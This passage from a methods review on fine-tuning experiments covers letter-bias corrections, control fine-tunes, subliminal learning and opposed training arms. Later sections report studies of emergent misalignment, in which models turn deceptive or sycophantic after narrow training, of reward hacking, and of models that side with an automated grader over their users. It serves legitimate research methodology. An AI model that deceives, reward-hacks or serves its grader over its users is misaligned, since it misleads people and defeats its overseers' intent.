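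PriDe's weak point is that it applies one prior to all the remaining questions. Suppose the bias on one question is 1.5 and the model has no preference between the answers. With tea at A, the observed log-odds are 1.5. Subtracting the prior of 0.90 leaves 0.60, so the model appears to prefer tea with a probability of 65%. Such errors cancel on average if tea is at A in half of the remaining questions and at B in the other half. Zheng and colleagues found that a prior estimated on one subject also reduced the bias in others, but accuracy fell slightly when the subjects were very different. They advise estimating the prior again when the questions change.

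With four options, an experimenter can test the assumption that the bias doesn't depend on the options' content. The four rotations of a question give 12 independent probabilities, and the equation has only six free parameters to fit them. If the fit is poor, the assumption is wrong for that question.

### What each correction changes

Ok and colleagues found that PriDe hardly stops answers from flipping, though it would if all questions shared one prior and the assumption held exactly. They applied several corrections to the same stored letter probabilities, using tests with at least three options, and measured the effect on the flip rate and on positional skew (how unevenly the flipping answers are spread across the letters). The table shows their average changes, converted from a log scale to percentages. The accuracy gap is a model's accuracy when all the correct answers are at its best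 letter minus its accuracy when they are all at its worst.

| Correction | Flip rate | Positional skew | Accuracy gap | Accuracy | Same wrong answer in every order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 16.7 points | – | – |
| PriDe | 0% | −32% | 9.6 | +0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Pooled calibration | −3% | −39% | 8.2 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Reversal product | −42% | −24% | 8.2 | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then reversal product | −42% | −37% | 5.3 | +2.9 | +6.6 |
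| Pooled calibration, then reversal product | −43% | −46% | 4.6 | +2.9 | +6.8 |

PriDe and the reversal product narrow the accuracy gap by similar amounts. PriDe divides by a prior, which mainly changes which options the flipping answers land on. Under PriDe, 3.5% of questions stopped flipping and 2.7% started, so the flip rate barely changed. The reversal product combines information from two orders and mainly makes answers flip less often. With it, the ranking of 10.6% of model pairs depended on option order, compared with 15.4% under PriDe or with no correction. Because the methods address different parts of the problem, applying a prior correction first and then the reversal product works better than either alone.

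However, a stable answer after correction is weak evidence that the correction worked. For about two in five of the questions that stopped flipping under the reversal product, the corrected answer was wrong, and it was usually the one the model had already chosen most often across the orders. Preference questions have no wrong answers, but a consistent choice may reflect a very weak preference, because the reversal product gives tea whether v is 0.05 or 3. Experimenters should report the choice, the size of the corrected log-odds, and the flip rate before correction.

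Ok and colleagues then tested the corrections by adding known patterns of letter preference to the stored scores for MMLU questions, re-estimating the priors and applying every method again. The answers from the reversal product did not change when the added preference favoured A and B over C and D, or A and C over B and D. The product removed almost none of a preference for the outer letters, A and D, over the inner ones, and only part of a preference for A alone. PriDe largely removed all of the added preferences.

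This matches what the algebra of mirrored letters predicts. It also explains why the reversal product only partly lowers skew in practice, because on four-option tests it couldn't cancel about half of the models' own letter preference. The test covers only a bias that adds to the log scores. Real biases may not always take that form, and the flips that remain after PriDe suggest that many vary from question to question.

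Guda and colleagues reported a less favourable result for PriDe. Across three small models and four tests, it lowered the recall spread by 24% on average but nearly tripled how much an option's probability varied when the options were reordered. This variation is also low for a model that gives every option the same probability, so some of the increase may reflect more decisive answers. A correction that improves one bias statistic can leave another unchanged or make it worse.

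With two options, averaging the log-odds of both orders avoids most of these trade-offs, and no separate prior is necessary.

### A separate prior for every arm

A prior estimated on the untrained model describes only that model's bias. If training changes the bias, dividing the trained arm's answers by the old prior leaves the change in place. Suppose again that tea is always at A, that no arm has any preference, and that fine-tuning raises the bias from 1 to 1.5:

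| | Untrained model | Trained arm | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 73% | 82% | 9 points |
| Both divided by the untrained model's prior | 50% | 62% | 12 points |
| Each divided by its own prior | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

Reusing the prior makes the false effect larger in percentage points, because it moves both figures toward the middle of the scale, where the same change in log-odds produces a larger change in percentage points. It also makes the result look more trustworthy, because the experimenter can truthfully say they corrected for letter bias.

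Such changes occurred in the bar exam models of Fernandes and colleagues, and they depend on the training data. Xue and colleagues' larger model leaned toward B after training on MMLU questions and away from B after training on CommonsenseQA. A prior estimated from the control fine-tune is therefore no safer to use for the trained arm. Each arm, seed and saved checkpoint in the comparison needs its own estimate, made from the same questions in the same orders.

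Some researchers train the bias away instead. Guda and colleagues trained a very small adapter, rewarding the model for giving each option the same probability in every order. This cut the variation between orders by 59% on average. A model could satisfy that goal by rating all options equally, so they also rewarded confident answers. Xue and colleagues trained models to reject pairings of letters with wrong options. After this training, moving the correct answers changed the smaller Llama 2 model's accuracy by an average of 2.7 points, down from 7.7. Neither method suits a preference experiment. Xue and colleagues' method needs questions with known answers, and Guda and colleagues' reward for confidence may strengthen the weak preferences that the experimenter is trying to measure. Any further training would also change the models being compared.

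### When only sampled answers are available

Many companies' interfaces return text without probabilities, so calibration, PriDe and the reversal product can't be used in their usual form. Zheng and colleagues instead estimated GPT-3.5 Turbo's probabilities by sampling 100 answers to a prompt and taking each letter's share. These estimates are noisy. If the model answers A 80 times out of 100 with tea at A and 60 times out of 100 with coffee at A, the corrected probability of tea is again 0.62, but the 95% interval for that question runs from about 0.54 to 0.69. Averaging over many questions narrows the interval.

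Shares of exactly 0% or 100% have no finite log-odds. Statisticians often fix this by adding half an answer to each count, but the result can mislead on a locked question, where the model picks the same letter in both orders. If a model answers A in all 20 samples in both orders, the adjusted log-odds of A are 3.7 each time and the estimated preference v is exactly zero. A model with a bias of 6 and a real preference of 1 would usually produce the same or nearly the same counts, so it is better to report such questions as locked than as neutral.

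Wei and colleagues proposed a rule for correcting single answers. They find the letter a model chooses most often, then ask each question twice, the second time with the options reversed. If the first answer is the favoured letter, they use the second answer instead. The rule helped on most tests with four options. On Winogrande, which has two, accuracy fell by 5.8 points for Google's PaLM 2 and by 5.3 for GPT-3.5, and they could not explain why.

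The rule is unsafe for two-option preference questions. Suppose the favoured letter is A, with tea at A in the first order and coffee at A in the second. If the model answers A both times, the rule takes the second answer, which is coffee. If it answers B both times, the rule keeps the first, which is also coffee. Every question where the chosen drink changes with the order therefore counts as coffee, so the rule replaces a letter bias with a bias against the option at A in the first order.

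Plain counterbalancing remains the best choice for sampled answers, and it is usually a better use of the budget than repeated sampling. Didenko and colleagues cite a comparison by Wang and colleagues in which GPT-4 judged pairs of texts under both approaches at equal cost. Its agreement with human judges was 60.9% with repeated samples in one order and 62.5% with fewer samples in balanced orders. ChatGPT's agreement was 55.6% and 58.7%, respectively.

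Didenko and colleagues' own survey of cultural values shows the risk of a fixed order. They asked each model every question 30 or 50 times, always with the options in the same order. They could identify which option expressed the value they were counting in 141 questions, and that option came second in 129 of them. A model that leans toward the second option would therefore score higher on that value across the whole survey. A pilot had found no substantial order effect, but its records don't include the number of questions, the models or the size of the effect. Since the repeated answers were nearly identical, reversing the options in half of the repeats would have tested for this bias without asking any more questions. Didenko and colleagues now plan a counterbalanced rerun on some of the models.

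## Untrained baselines and control fine-tunes

Counterbalancing isolates a model's content preference but can't show where that preference came from. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the untrained model removes the part of the preference that existed before fine-tuning. A control fine-tune is needed to also remove the general effects of training, and researchers build these controls in several ways that don't all remove the same effects.

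### What each control holds fixed

Whatever a control shares with the trained arm can't explain a difference between them. The table lists the common kinds of control by what they share and what they leave open:

| Control | Shared with the trained arm | What can still explain a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | Starting weights | Anything about the training |
| Neutral content | Starting weights, settings, amount and format of training | The praise of tea, and any other difference between the texts |
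| Same prompts, different completions | All of that, plus the prompts | Any difference between the completions |
| Shuffled pairs | All of that, plus every completion | Which completion follows which prompt |
| Random data | Starting weights, settings, amount and format of training | Everything that separates the texts from noise |

Fine-tuning data often consist of prompts paired with the completions that the model should learn to give. In the tea experiment, one pair might be the question "What should I serve my guests?" and an answer recommending a pot of tea. A control with neutral content could use questions and answers about bicycles. A control with the same prompts would keep the question about guests but answer it without recommending a drink. A shuffled control would keep all the tea answers but pair each with a different question. A control with random data could use strings of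 digits of the right length from a random-number generator.

### Subliminal learning

Some of the clearest examples of these controls come from research on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's preference from data that never mention it. Cloud and colleagues, who first described the effect, told one model (the teacher) to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy (the student) on the numbers. Gisler and colleagues report that the student chose the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. The control for this experiment has to be data from a teacher without the preference, because the numbers contain no passages about owls to delete.

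Gisler and colleagues used sentences instead of numbers. They had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 1,000 factual sentences that avoided animals, on subjects such as microscopes and software updates. GPT-4.1 nano then paraphrased each sentence 15 or 16 times, either as a "trait" teacher, with a system prompt that told it to love a certain animal, or as a neutral teacher with no system prompt. Another model scored how faithful each paraphrase was, and the researchers threw out the weaker ones, along with any that contained words associated with the animal ("ocean" and "swim", for example, in the case of the dolphin). Each student saw 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases over ten epochs. The table shows how often the models named each animal:

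| Animal | Untrained | Neutral teacher | Trait teacher | Trait minus untrained | Trait minus neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% | 21.1 points | 19.1 points |
| Eagle | 13.6% | 18.9% | 30.1% | 16.5 | 11.1 |
| Owl | 12.9% | 13.4% | 16.9% | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Elephant | 6.0% | 8.8% | 11.4% | 5.4 | 2.6 |
| Wolf | 2.9% | 3.4% | 5.5% | 2.6 | 2.1 |

The difference between the trait and neutral arms was statistically significant for every animal except the owl. Measuring the effect against the neutral arm instead of the untrained baseline barely changes the dolphin result but halves the elephant result, because paraphrases from a teacher with no special preference for elephants also raised the elephant's share by 2.8 points. That rise was significant, as was the neutral arm's 5.3-point rise for the eagle.

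A second experiment used sentences hostile to the animal, such as descriptions of dolphins as vicious bullies. Because these sentences mention dolphins constantly, the student might name the dolphin more often just from repeated exposure to the word. To test this, the neutral arm used a student trained on sentences from a neutral teacher. It named the dolphin 34.4% of the time, within chance of the untrained model's 31.8%, while the student of the dolphin-loving teacher named it 52.5% of the time. For the eagle, the rates were 14.0% for the untrained model, 13.5% with the neutral teacher and 26.3% with the eagle-loving teacher.

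In the two neutral arms for the eagle, the model named the eagle 18.9% of the time after training on the unrelated sentences and 13.5% after training on the hostile ones, although the same teacher without a system prompt had paraphrased both sets. If Gisler and colleagues had compared the trait arm from the first experiment with the neutral arm from the second, they would have measured an effect of 16.6 points instead of 11.1. A neutral arm is therefore a suitable control only for a trait arm built from the same source texts.

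In this design, the trait teacher had a system prompt and the neutral teacher had none, so the arms differ in more than the love of dolphins. An instruction to love any animal might make the paraphrases warmer, and a student trained on warmer text might name the most popular animal more often. A student of the eagle-loving teacher would be a stricter control for the dolphin arm. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) avoids a similar problem by using a "placebo teacher". Its trait teachers learned to favour an animal from invented documents, and its placebo teacher trained on invented documents that mentioned no animals, so the students in both arms learned from a fine-tuned teacher.

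### A baseline for every prompt

An untrained model's preference depends on how the experimenter asks for it, and the system prompt is part of the question. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the number experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. They trained students on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers under three system prompts. One was the model's default, which begins "You are Qwen", another had ChatGPT's name in its place, and the third was empty. They then tested every student under all three prompts and repeated the experiment with LoRA adapters of different ranks (the rank sets how many weights an adapter trains). These are the shares of answers that named the wolf:

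| Prompt in training | Prompt in test | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 22.0% |
| ChatGPT | Qwen | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Empty | Qwen | 1.6% | 1.6% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Qwen | ChatGPT | 16.8% | 18.8% | 19.9% | 15.5% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 61.0% | 97.9% | 95.7% | 17.9% |
| Empty | ChatGPT | 16.5% | 18.0% | 18.8% | 15.5% |
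| Qwen | Empty | 11.4% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.7% |
| ChatGPT | Empty | 11.9% | 13.0% | 13.0% | 10.8% |
| Empty | Empty | 13.1% | 19.9% | 16.0% | 11.4% |

The paper's table gives a single untrained rate of naming the wolf, 8.9%, for all three test prompts. When the training and test prompts differ, a student's rate hardly depends on the training prompt or the rank. It stays at about 1% to 2% under the Qwen prompt, 11% to 13% under the empty one and 16% to 20% under the ChatGPT one. The simplest explanation is that the untrained model already differs this much between prompts, and that 8.9% isn't its rate under any of them. A student that names the wolf 1% of the time therefore probably hasn't learned to avoid wolves, and one at 19% probably hasn't doubled its preference for them. If this explanation is right, the student that reached 50.4% under the Qwen prompt gained about 49 points, not the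 41.5 calculated from the table's untrained rate.

Wu and colleagues tested each untrained model separately under each system prompt. In six of their ten models, the belief the model chose most often changed with the prompt. Llama-3.3-70B chose "worthy" replies on 17% of the questions when the prompt described it as an ordinary person talking with a counsellor, and on 30% with no system prompt. An experimenter who measured the baseline in one of these conditions and the trained model in the other would find a 13-point change even if training had no effect. Wu and colleagues avoided this by comparing each trained model with the untrained one under the same prompt and on the same questions.

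The wolf results also show that a control needs an adapter of the same rank as the trained arm. When training and test used identical prompts, the Qwen student named the wolf 1.0% of the time at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning under full fine-tuning, so they call it an artifact of LoRA. Tang and colleagues did find it under full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M, a small open model, so LoRA is not always necessary. Training settings affect how much a model learns from the same texts, so a control with different settings may show a different general effect.

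### A neutral control that favoured one answer

A control fine-tune can acquire a clear preference from texts that seem to express none. The best example comes from a carefully matched experiment by Wu and colleagues. For each everyday situation, GPT-4o wrote seven first-person replies in a single call, six from the standpoint of different beliefs about the self and one that was emotionally neutral. The seven training sets therefore shared the same situations, questions and system prompt, and each had 342 or 343 replies. The researchers trained neutral adapters for three models, with three seeds per model.

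The neutral adapters made the models much more likely to choose "worthy" replies. On the 60 questions used for the main analysis, Llama-3.1-8B chose the "worthy" reply 25% of the time before training and about half the time after neutral training, a rise of 24.4 points. Choosing evenly among the six replies would give about 17%. The rise was 13.9 points in Qwen3-8B and 15.6 in Gemma-4-E4B. The "worthy" adapters exceeded the neutral ones by only 5.0 to 16.7 points, depending on the model and seed, so neutral training alone could produce roughly half or more of the apparent effect of the "worthy" training.

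Wu and colleagues do not explain this control bias. One possible explanation is that calm replies suggest self-worth. Someone who shrugs off a late bus sounds more like a person who feels worthy than one who feels worthless, so a model trained to give calm replies may assign a higher probability to the "worthy" option. Another possible explanation is that every adapter, including the neutral one, taught the model to talk like a person instead of an assistant. The study's test of replies to users in distress provides some evidence for this kind of effect. Models with the neutral adapters suggested seeking help less often than the untrained models did, by 33 points in Llama-3.1-8B and 23 in Qwen3-8B. The researchers attribute that change to training a model to speak as a person.

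If calm caused the shift, and the "worthy" replies were less calm than the neutral ones, the general effect was smaller in the "worthy" arm. Subtracting the neutral arm's shift then removes too much, so 5.0 to 16.7 points is an underestimate. For other beliefs, the estimate can be too high. The neutral adapters chose "worthy" more often, so they must have chosen some other beliefs less often, and subtracting a decrease makes an estimate larger.

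### Why the control cancels out of an average

Wu and colleagues also report that the average difference between the belief adapters and the neutral ones across all six beliefs is 22.0, 19.2 and 18.9 points in the three models. These figures are the same as the average changes from the untrained model. The neutral adapters' large lean toward "worthy" does not affect them.

The reason is that a model gives one answer per question, so its shares over the K options add up to 100% in every arm. If the control raises some shares, it must lower others by the same total. Let c be the control's change in the share of option k, compared with the untrained model. Then

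c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ = 0

where the sum runs over all K options. Now let a be the change that an arm trained on an option makes to the share of that same option. Measured against the control, the effect of training on option 1 is a₁ − c₁, and so on. The average over all the options is

average of (a − c) = average of a − average of c = average of a

because the changes in the control average to zero. An invented experiment with three drinks shows what this hides. Each row has its own trained arm, and all of them share one control:

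| Drink | Untrained | Control | Arm trained on this drink | Minus untrained | Minus control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 30% | 50% | 60% | +30 points | +10 points |
| Coffee | 40% | 30% | 40% | 0 | +10 |
| Water | 30% | 20% | 30% | 0 | +10 |
| Average | | | | +10 | +10 |

Both comparisons give an average of 10 points, but their results for single drinks differ widely. An experimenter who trained only the tea arm and compared it with the untrained model would report an effect three times too large, while one who trained only the coffee arm would report no effect.

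The matching averages in the study are therefore no evidence that neutral training had little effect. They would match with any control, even one that answered "worthy" to every question. The useful evidence is in the comparisons for single beliefs. In each of the three models, the belief adapter chose its own belief more often than the neutral adapter of the same seed did, in all 18 combinations of belief and seed.

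Averaging the effect across targets cancels any general effect that adds the same number of points to an option in every arm, even without a control. This works only if every option serves once as the target, on the same questions, and the calculation uses shares instead of log-odds, because only shares add up to a fixed total. The animal experiments don't meet the first condition, because Gisler and colleagues tested five animals and a model can name many others. Neutral training raised the shares of all five, by 2.2 points on average, at the expense of other answers. The average effect is therefore 9.9 points against the untrained model and 7.7 against the control.

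With a single target, such as tea, nothing cancels and the whole of the control's bias enters the estimate.

### The same prompts with different completions

A much larger set of matched controls comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause this effect. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained controls on the same prompts with well-behaved completions. For example, one model might learn bad answers to a set of medical questions, while its control learns good answers to them.

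They then tested every model for eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them). They scored each as

score = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model now misbehaves every time. Across all models and datasets, the arms trained on bad completions averaged 0.233 and the controls −0.023. These are some of the separate figures:

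| Behaviour | Bad completions | Control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.429 | −0.114 | 0.543 |
| Hallucination | 0.254 | 0.029 | 0.225 |
| Discrimination | 0.236 | −0.007 | 0.243 |
| Sycophancy | 0.127 | 0.000 | 0.126 |

Many of the test prompts invite bad behaviour. Any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, so the trained arms might simply have become more likely to behave badly when prompted to. Comparison with the untrained baseline can't rule this out, but the controls had the same amount of training on the same prompts and hardly changed on average.

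The control arms did become more honest on the deception measure. The scale somewhat exaggerates this change, since a score of −0.114 is a fall of about five percentage points for a model that initially deceives in 57% of its answers. Still, the control accounts for about a fifth of the 0.543 difference. Training on good answers may have taught honesty, much as training on bad ones taught dishonesty. If so, the controls are not neutral, and the difference measures how far apart good and bad answers push a model, rather than the effect of bad answers alone.

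Ministral-3-14B, trained on secure code as the control for insecure code, moved far in the wrong direction, scoring 0.275, while no other control scored above 0.090. The secure-code data were the only control set that did not reuse the prompts of its counterpart, sharing only the subject and format. Domingues and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on code in general caused part of the shift and treat the case as a possible confound.

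Training on code can't be the whole explanation, because the other seven models trained on the same secure code without a comparable change. Ministral also changed most in the other arms, by an average of 0.565, so it may be unusually easy to disturb. The change could also be due to chance, since each arm had only one training run. Ministral's score after training on insecure code can't count as an effect of the insecurity until the 0.275 change after training on secure code is explained. The average of −0.023 over all the controls doesn't show this change, which is a good reason to compare each model with its own control and report each comparison separately.

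### Shuffled pairs and random data

Shuffling keeps all the text in the training data and changes only how it is paired. İşcan (2026), in *Form, Not Content?*, used it to test whether small code models can learn from information about failed programs. One adapter was trained on tasks paired with their own errors, and a placebo adapter was trained on the same tasks and errors, mismatched. With four attempts per task, the untrained model and the model with the real adapter each passed the public tests at least once on 8 tasks, and the model with the placebo adapter did so on 10. These results show no sign that the errors' content helped, but the numbers are small and İşcan did not test whether the conditions were equivalent.

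If the real adapter had passed 10 tasks and the untrained model 8, the placebo's 10 would have shown that the gain did not depend on matching errors to tasks. A shuffled control is useful in this way only when the model is meant to learn from how prompts and completions are paired. In the tea experiment, it is meant to learn from the completions themselves. An answer that recommends a pot of tea still praises tea when it follows a question about trains, so a model trained on the shuffled data would also learn to prefer tea, and subtracting its result would remove much of the learned preference. Shuffling would suit an experiment that tries to teach a connection, such as preferring tea in the morning and coffee after lunch.

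The same problem is less obvious in subliminal learning, since nobody can see where in the numbers the preference lies. Tang and colleagues describe two earlier studies in which researchers shuffled a teacher's numbers across all its responses. The shuffling sharply reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma, and the researchers concluded that the preference depended on the order of the numbers.

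Tang and colleagues tested data that was closer to random. They collected the first number from each of 10,000 responses by a biased teacher and counted how often each number occurred. Then they took responses from the untrained model, kept the prompts and lengths, and replaced every number with an independent random draw at the teacher's frequencies. In three versions of Pythia-160M, students trained on these numbers still acquired 40% to 92% as much of the preference as students trained on the teacher's real sequences. In four OLMo models with a billion parameters, tested only on a preference for elephants, the range was 5% to 36%.

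Fine-tuning on a list of random numbers can give some models a preference for an animal if the numbers' frequencies come from a teacher with that preference. An experimenter who used such a list as a "meaningless" control in Pythia would subtract a large part of the effect under study.

Numbers drawn with equal probability, with no model involved, can't carry a teacher's preference. They may disturb the student in other ways, though, because they don't look like anything it would write. A control made from the untrained model's own output is gentler, for a mathematical reason. Fine-tuning changes the weights along the gradient of ln p(y), where p(y) is the probability the model gives to a text y. If the texts come from the model itself, each occurs with probability p(y), and the average push is

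sum of p(y) × gradient of ln p(y) = gradient of the sum of p(y) = gradient of 1 = 0

At the start of training, a model's own texts don't shift it in any particular direction on average, but random numbers shift it away from its own habits and toward using each number equally often.

This balance holds only for a complete, unfiltered sample and only during the first steps. Gisler and colleagues sampled their unrelated paraphrases at a temperature of 1.4, which makes improbable wordings more common, and then filtered them. Either step could have contributed to the rise in eagle and elephant answers after neutral training. In their number experiments, Tang and colleagues trained the control students on numbers from the untrained model. After long training, these students had lost about as much general language ability as the trained arms but had not acquired the preference. This showed that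 damage to the model does not by itself produce a preference for an animal.

### Whether any text is neutral

No training text seems to be neutral for every question. Fine-tuning on neutral paraphrases of factual sentences made a model name the eagle more often, fine-tuning on neutral reactions to a late bus raised its apparent self-worth, and fine-tuning on well-behaved completions made models less deceptive. But a text can be neutral enough for a particular question. An experimenter can check this by asking both the control and the untrained model the preference questions and reporting how the answers changed.

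How far a control moves from the untrained model does not show whether it is a good control. If the control and the trained arm moved for the same reason, subtracting the control correctly removes that shared shift. Suppose the trained arm's texts are cheerful, and cheerful texts on any subject shift a model's preference toward tea. A control trained on dry texts about bicycles might show no change, and subtracting it would leave the effect of cheerfulness in the result. A control's texts should resemble the trained arm's in everything but the content under study, and the experimenter should choose the control before seeing the results. Training five controls and reporting only the one closest to the untrained model lets the experimenter choose the size of the reported effect.

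When the texts differ in several ways at once, one control usually can't match them in every way. In the study by Wu and colleagues, the neutral replies matched the belief replies in situation and form but not in emotional tone, so an adapter trained on "worthless" replies might have learned only a gloomy tone. The other negative beliefs serve as a second control because their replies are gloomy too. After training, Llama-3.1-8B chose a reply with the trained tone, positive or negative, 76.9% of the time. If it had learned only tone, it would have split these choices evenly among the three beliefs with that tone, giving each 25.6%. That is about 9 points above the 16.7% each belief would get from an even split among all six. The trained belief's share actually rose by 23.1 points, so tone could explain a little over a third of the rise. The proportion is similar for Gemma-4-E4B, at 6.7 of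 17.5 points.

The same comparison showed that training on one of the beliefs didn't work as intended. Averaged over the ten models, training on "unlovable" replies raised the choice of "unlovable" by 9.5 points and the choice of "worthless" by 13.7. The experiment would have looked successful if "unlovable" had been the only negative option.

Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that such spillover is common. In each of 30 settings, they trained 30 students, each on data from a teacher with a different favourite, such as a different colour. They then measured how much the log-probability of each of the 30 answers rose in every student. In 678 of the 900 students, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite. Training on data from a teacher that favoured emerald, for instance, could raise "green" more than "emerald".

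That count uses raw gains, so some of the winners may be answers that rise after any training of this kind. The full grid of teachers and answers makes it possible to remove this effect:

corrected gain = gain − average for the teacher − average for the answer + overall average

The average for the answer "green" is its mean gain over all 30 teachers, most of which favour another colour. It works as a control fine-tune repeated 30 times, and it matches the trained arm closely because every student learned from a teacher with some favourite colour. After this correction, gains were still larger among related answers, such as colours of similar hue, in all 30 settings. The tea experiment could check for this by adding other hot drinks to its questions. If cocoa gains as much as tea, fine-tuning on the texts has not produced a preference for tea in particular.

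Repeated controls are also necessary when the effect is small, because a single control run can be high or low by chance. Tang and colleagues counted a student as showing transfer only if its preference for the animal exceeded that of every control. When teacher and student started from the same Pythia model, 97% of the students passed, with a median gain of 35.3 points over their matched controls. When teacher and student differed in both initial weights and the order of pretraining data, 19% passed, and the median gain among those was 0.8 points.

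In the tea experiment, two controls would cover the most obvious alternatives, one trained on equally cheerful texts about bicycles and one on plain texts about drinks. Suppose the trained arm chooses tea 82% of the time after counterbalancing, the cheerful control 75% and the plain control 70%. The estimated effect is then 0.42 in log-odds against the cheerful control and 0.67 against the plain one. Neither figure is the right one, because the cheerful control's texts aren't about drinks and the plain control's texts aren't cheerful. A third control, trained to praise coffee in the same words, would match the tea texts in both subject and tone.

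## Training two arms toward opposite answers

Fine-tuning another copy of the model on texts that praise coffee in the same words as the tea texts should also change its answers, but in the opposite direction. An experimenter can compare this coffee arm directly with the tea arm.

As before, let v be the untrained model's preference for tea in log-odds and g the general training effect. The tea texts add t in favour of tea, and the coffee texts add c in favour of coffee. With counterbalanced questions,

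log-odds of tea in the tea arm = v + g + t

log-odds of tea in the coffee arm = v + g − c

difference = t + c

Subtracting one arm's result from the other's cancels both the starting preference and the shared training effect. If the two sets of texts are equally effective, half the difference is the learned preference. If tea is always option A, the subtraction also cancels the answer bias, provided that training changed that bias equally in both arms.

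General effects that differ between the arms do not cancel. Suppose the tea texts describe quiet evenings, the coffee texts describe busy mornings, and calm writing on any subject moves the model toward tea. The difference between the arms is then t + c plus the gap between the two general effects, and the experimenter would count all of it as learned.

The two arms also can't show which of them moved. Suppose the untrained model chooses tea 65% of the time, the tea arm 82% and the coffee arm 60%. The difference between the arms is 1.11 in log-odds, and at least three explanations fit:

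| Explanation | General effect g | Taught by tea texts, t | Taught by coffee texts, c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sets of texts worked equally well | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Training had no general effect | 0 | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| The coffee texts taught nothing | −0.21 | 1.11 | 0 |

### Implanting opposite beliefs about a grader

The most thorough use of opposed arms so far is in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI of what models learn from reinforcement learning (RL). In this kind of training, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and the model becomes more likely to produce whatever scored well. The model might learn to do what its users and developers want, or to do what it expects the grader to reward. Both usually lead to the same behaviour, so its ordinary behaviour can't show which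 it learned. The study therefore gave copies of the same model opposite beliefs about the grader and compared what they did.

Højmark and colleagues implanted the beliefs by synthetic document fine-tuning. In this method, researchers describe an imaginary world in which a claim is true. A language model breaks the description into facts and expands these into thousands of news articles, memos, transcripts and papers. The researchers then fine-tune the model being studied on these documents as if they were ordinary pretraining text. Højmark and colleagues used about 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens, for each claim.

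Models can act on claims implanted in this way. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught a model that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, and it used the higher temperature to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Models usually kept such beliefs when debating an opposing model, whereas models that had only read a claim in their prompt tended to abandon it. But implanted claims that contradict basic knowledge of the world remained fragile. Implanted beliefs can also fail to change behaviour as intended. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking (scoring well by cheating) as compatible with good behaviour did not prevent the wider misbehaviour that can follow from learning to reward hack.

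Højmark and colleagues chose three Python style choices with no right answer: one-line list comprehensions or explicit loops, single or double quotation marks, and handling errors or letting them stop the program. Their documents described the preferences of four "authorities": OpenAI's grader, the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership, and a fictional EU law. They used the EU law as a low-salience control because they expected it to matter least to a model writing code. The documents never showed a model following any authority's preferences, because the model being trained might then have copied that behavior.

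These documents give the model a belief so that the researchers can see whose wishes it already follows, whereas the texts in the tea experiment are meant to create a preference.

### Why one authority was not enough

At first, the training documents for each model described only one authority. For example, the researchers trained one copy on documents saying that EU law required comprehensions and another on documents saying that it required loops, then measured how much the two copies' code differed. They tried this on models they had trained to please a particular authority. The difference was about the same whichever authority the documents described, so it didn't reveal which one a model had learned to please.

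The models' written reasoning showed why. A model trained to please OpenAI's leaders read that EU law required comprehensions, concluded that the leaders would want to comply, and used comprehensions to please them. Højmark and colleagues call this belief transfer. It can be rational, since a model whose goal is to serve its users might infer their preferences from the grader's.

Training two arms toward opposite answers cancels only the effects that push both arms the same way. It can't remove belief transfer on its own, because belief transfer reverses when the documents do. For example, a copy of the model trained on documents saying the law requires loops infers that the leadership wants loops. That inference adds to the difference between the arms, just as a learned preference would.

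The researchers therefore put a conflict inside each arm. One copy read that the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the other read the reverse. Let p be the pull of the grader's taste on the model's code and q the pull of the users' taste, both in log-odds. If the effects add, then

log-odds of comprehensions, grader wants them = v + g + p − q

log-odds of comprehensions, users want them = v + g − p + q

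contrastive gap = 2(p − q)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The gap measures only the difference between the two pulls, so a gap of zero could mean that the model weighs both parties equally or that it ignores the documents.

Højmark and colleagues calculate the gap by subtracting the log-odds of a style in one arm from its log-odds in the other. They first add one imaginary answer of each kind to the counts to keep the results finite.

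The comparison is fair only if the documents for each side are equally well argued. Every set had 4,600 documents, and the largest and smallest sets differed by only 447 tokens in about 10 million. The researchers also matched the tone, structure and variety of the documents.

### Testing the method on known loyalties

Højmark and colleagues checked whether the gap shows whose wishes a model follows by testing models for which they already knew the answer. They fine-tuned three copies of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. They then applied the contrastive method to each copy on four sets of coding tasks.

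On short Python tasks, each of the three models favored the choice of the authority it had learned to please. For example, the grader-loyal model used comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when the grader preferred comprehensions and users preferred loops than when those preferences were swapped. On the other three sets of tasks, the grader-loyal and leadership-loyal models again favored their own authority's choice, but the user-loyal model slightly favored the grader's.

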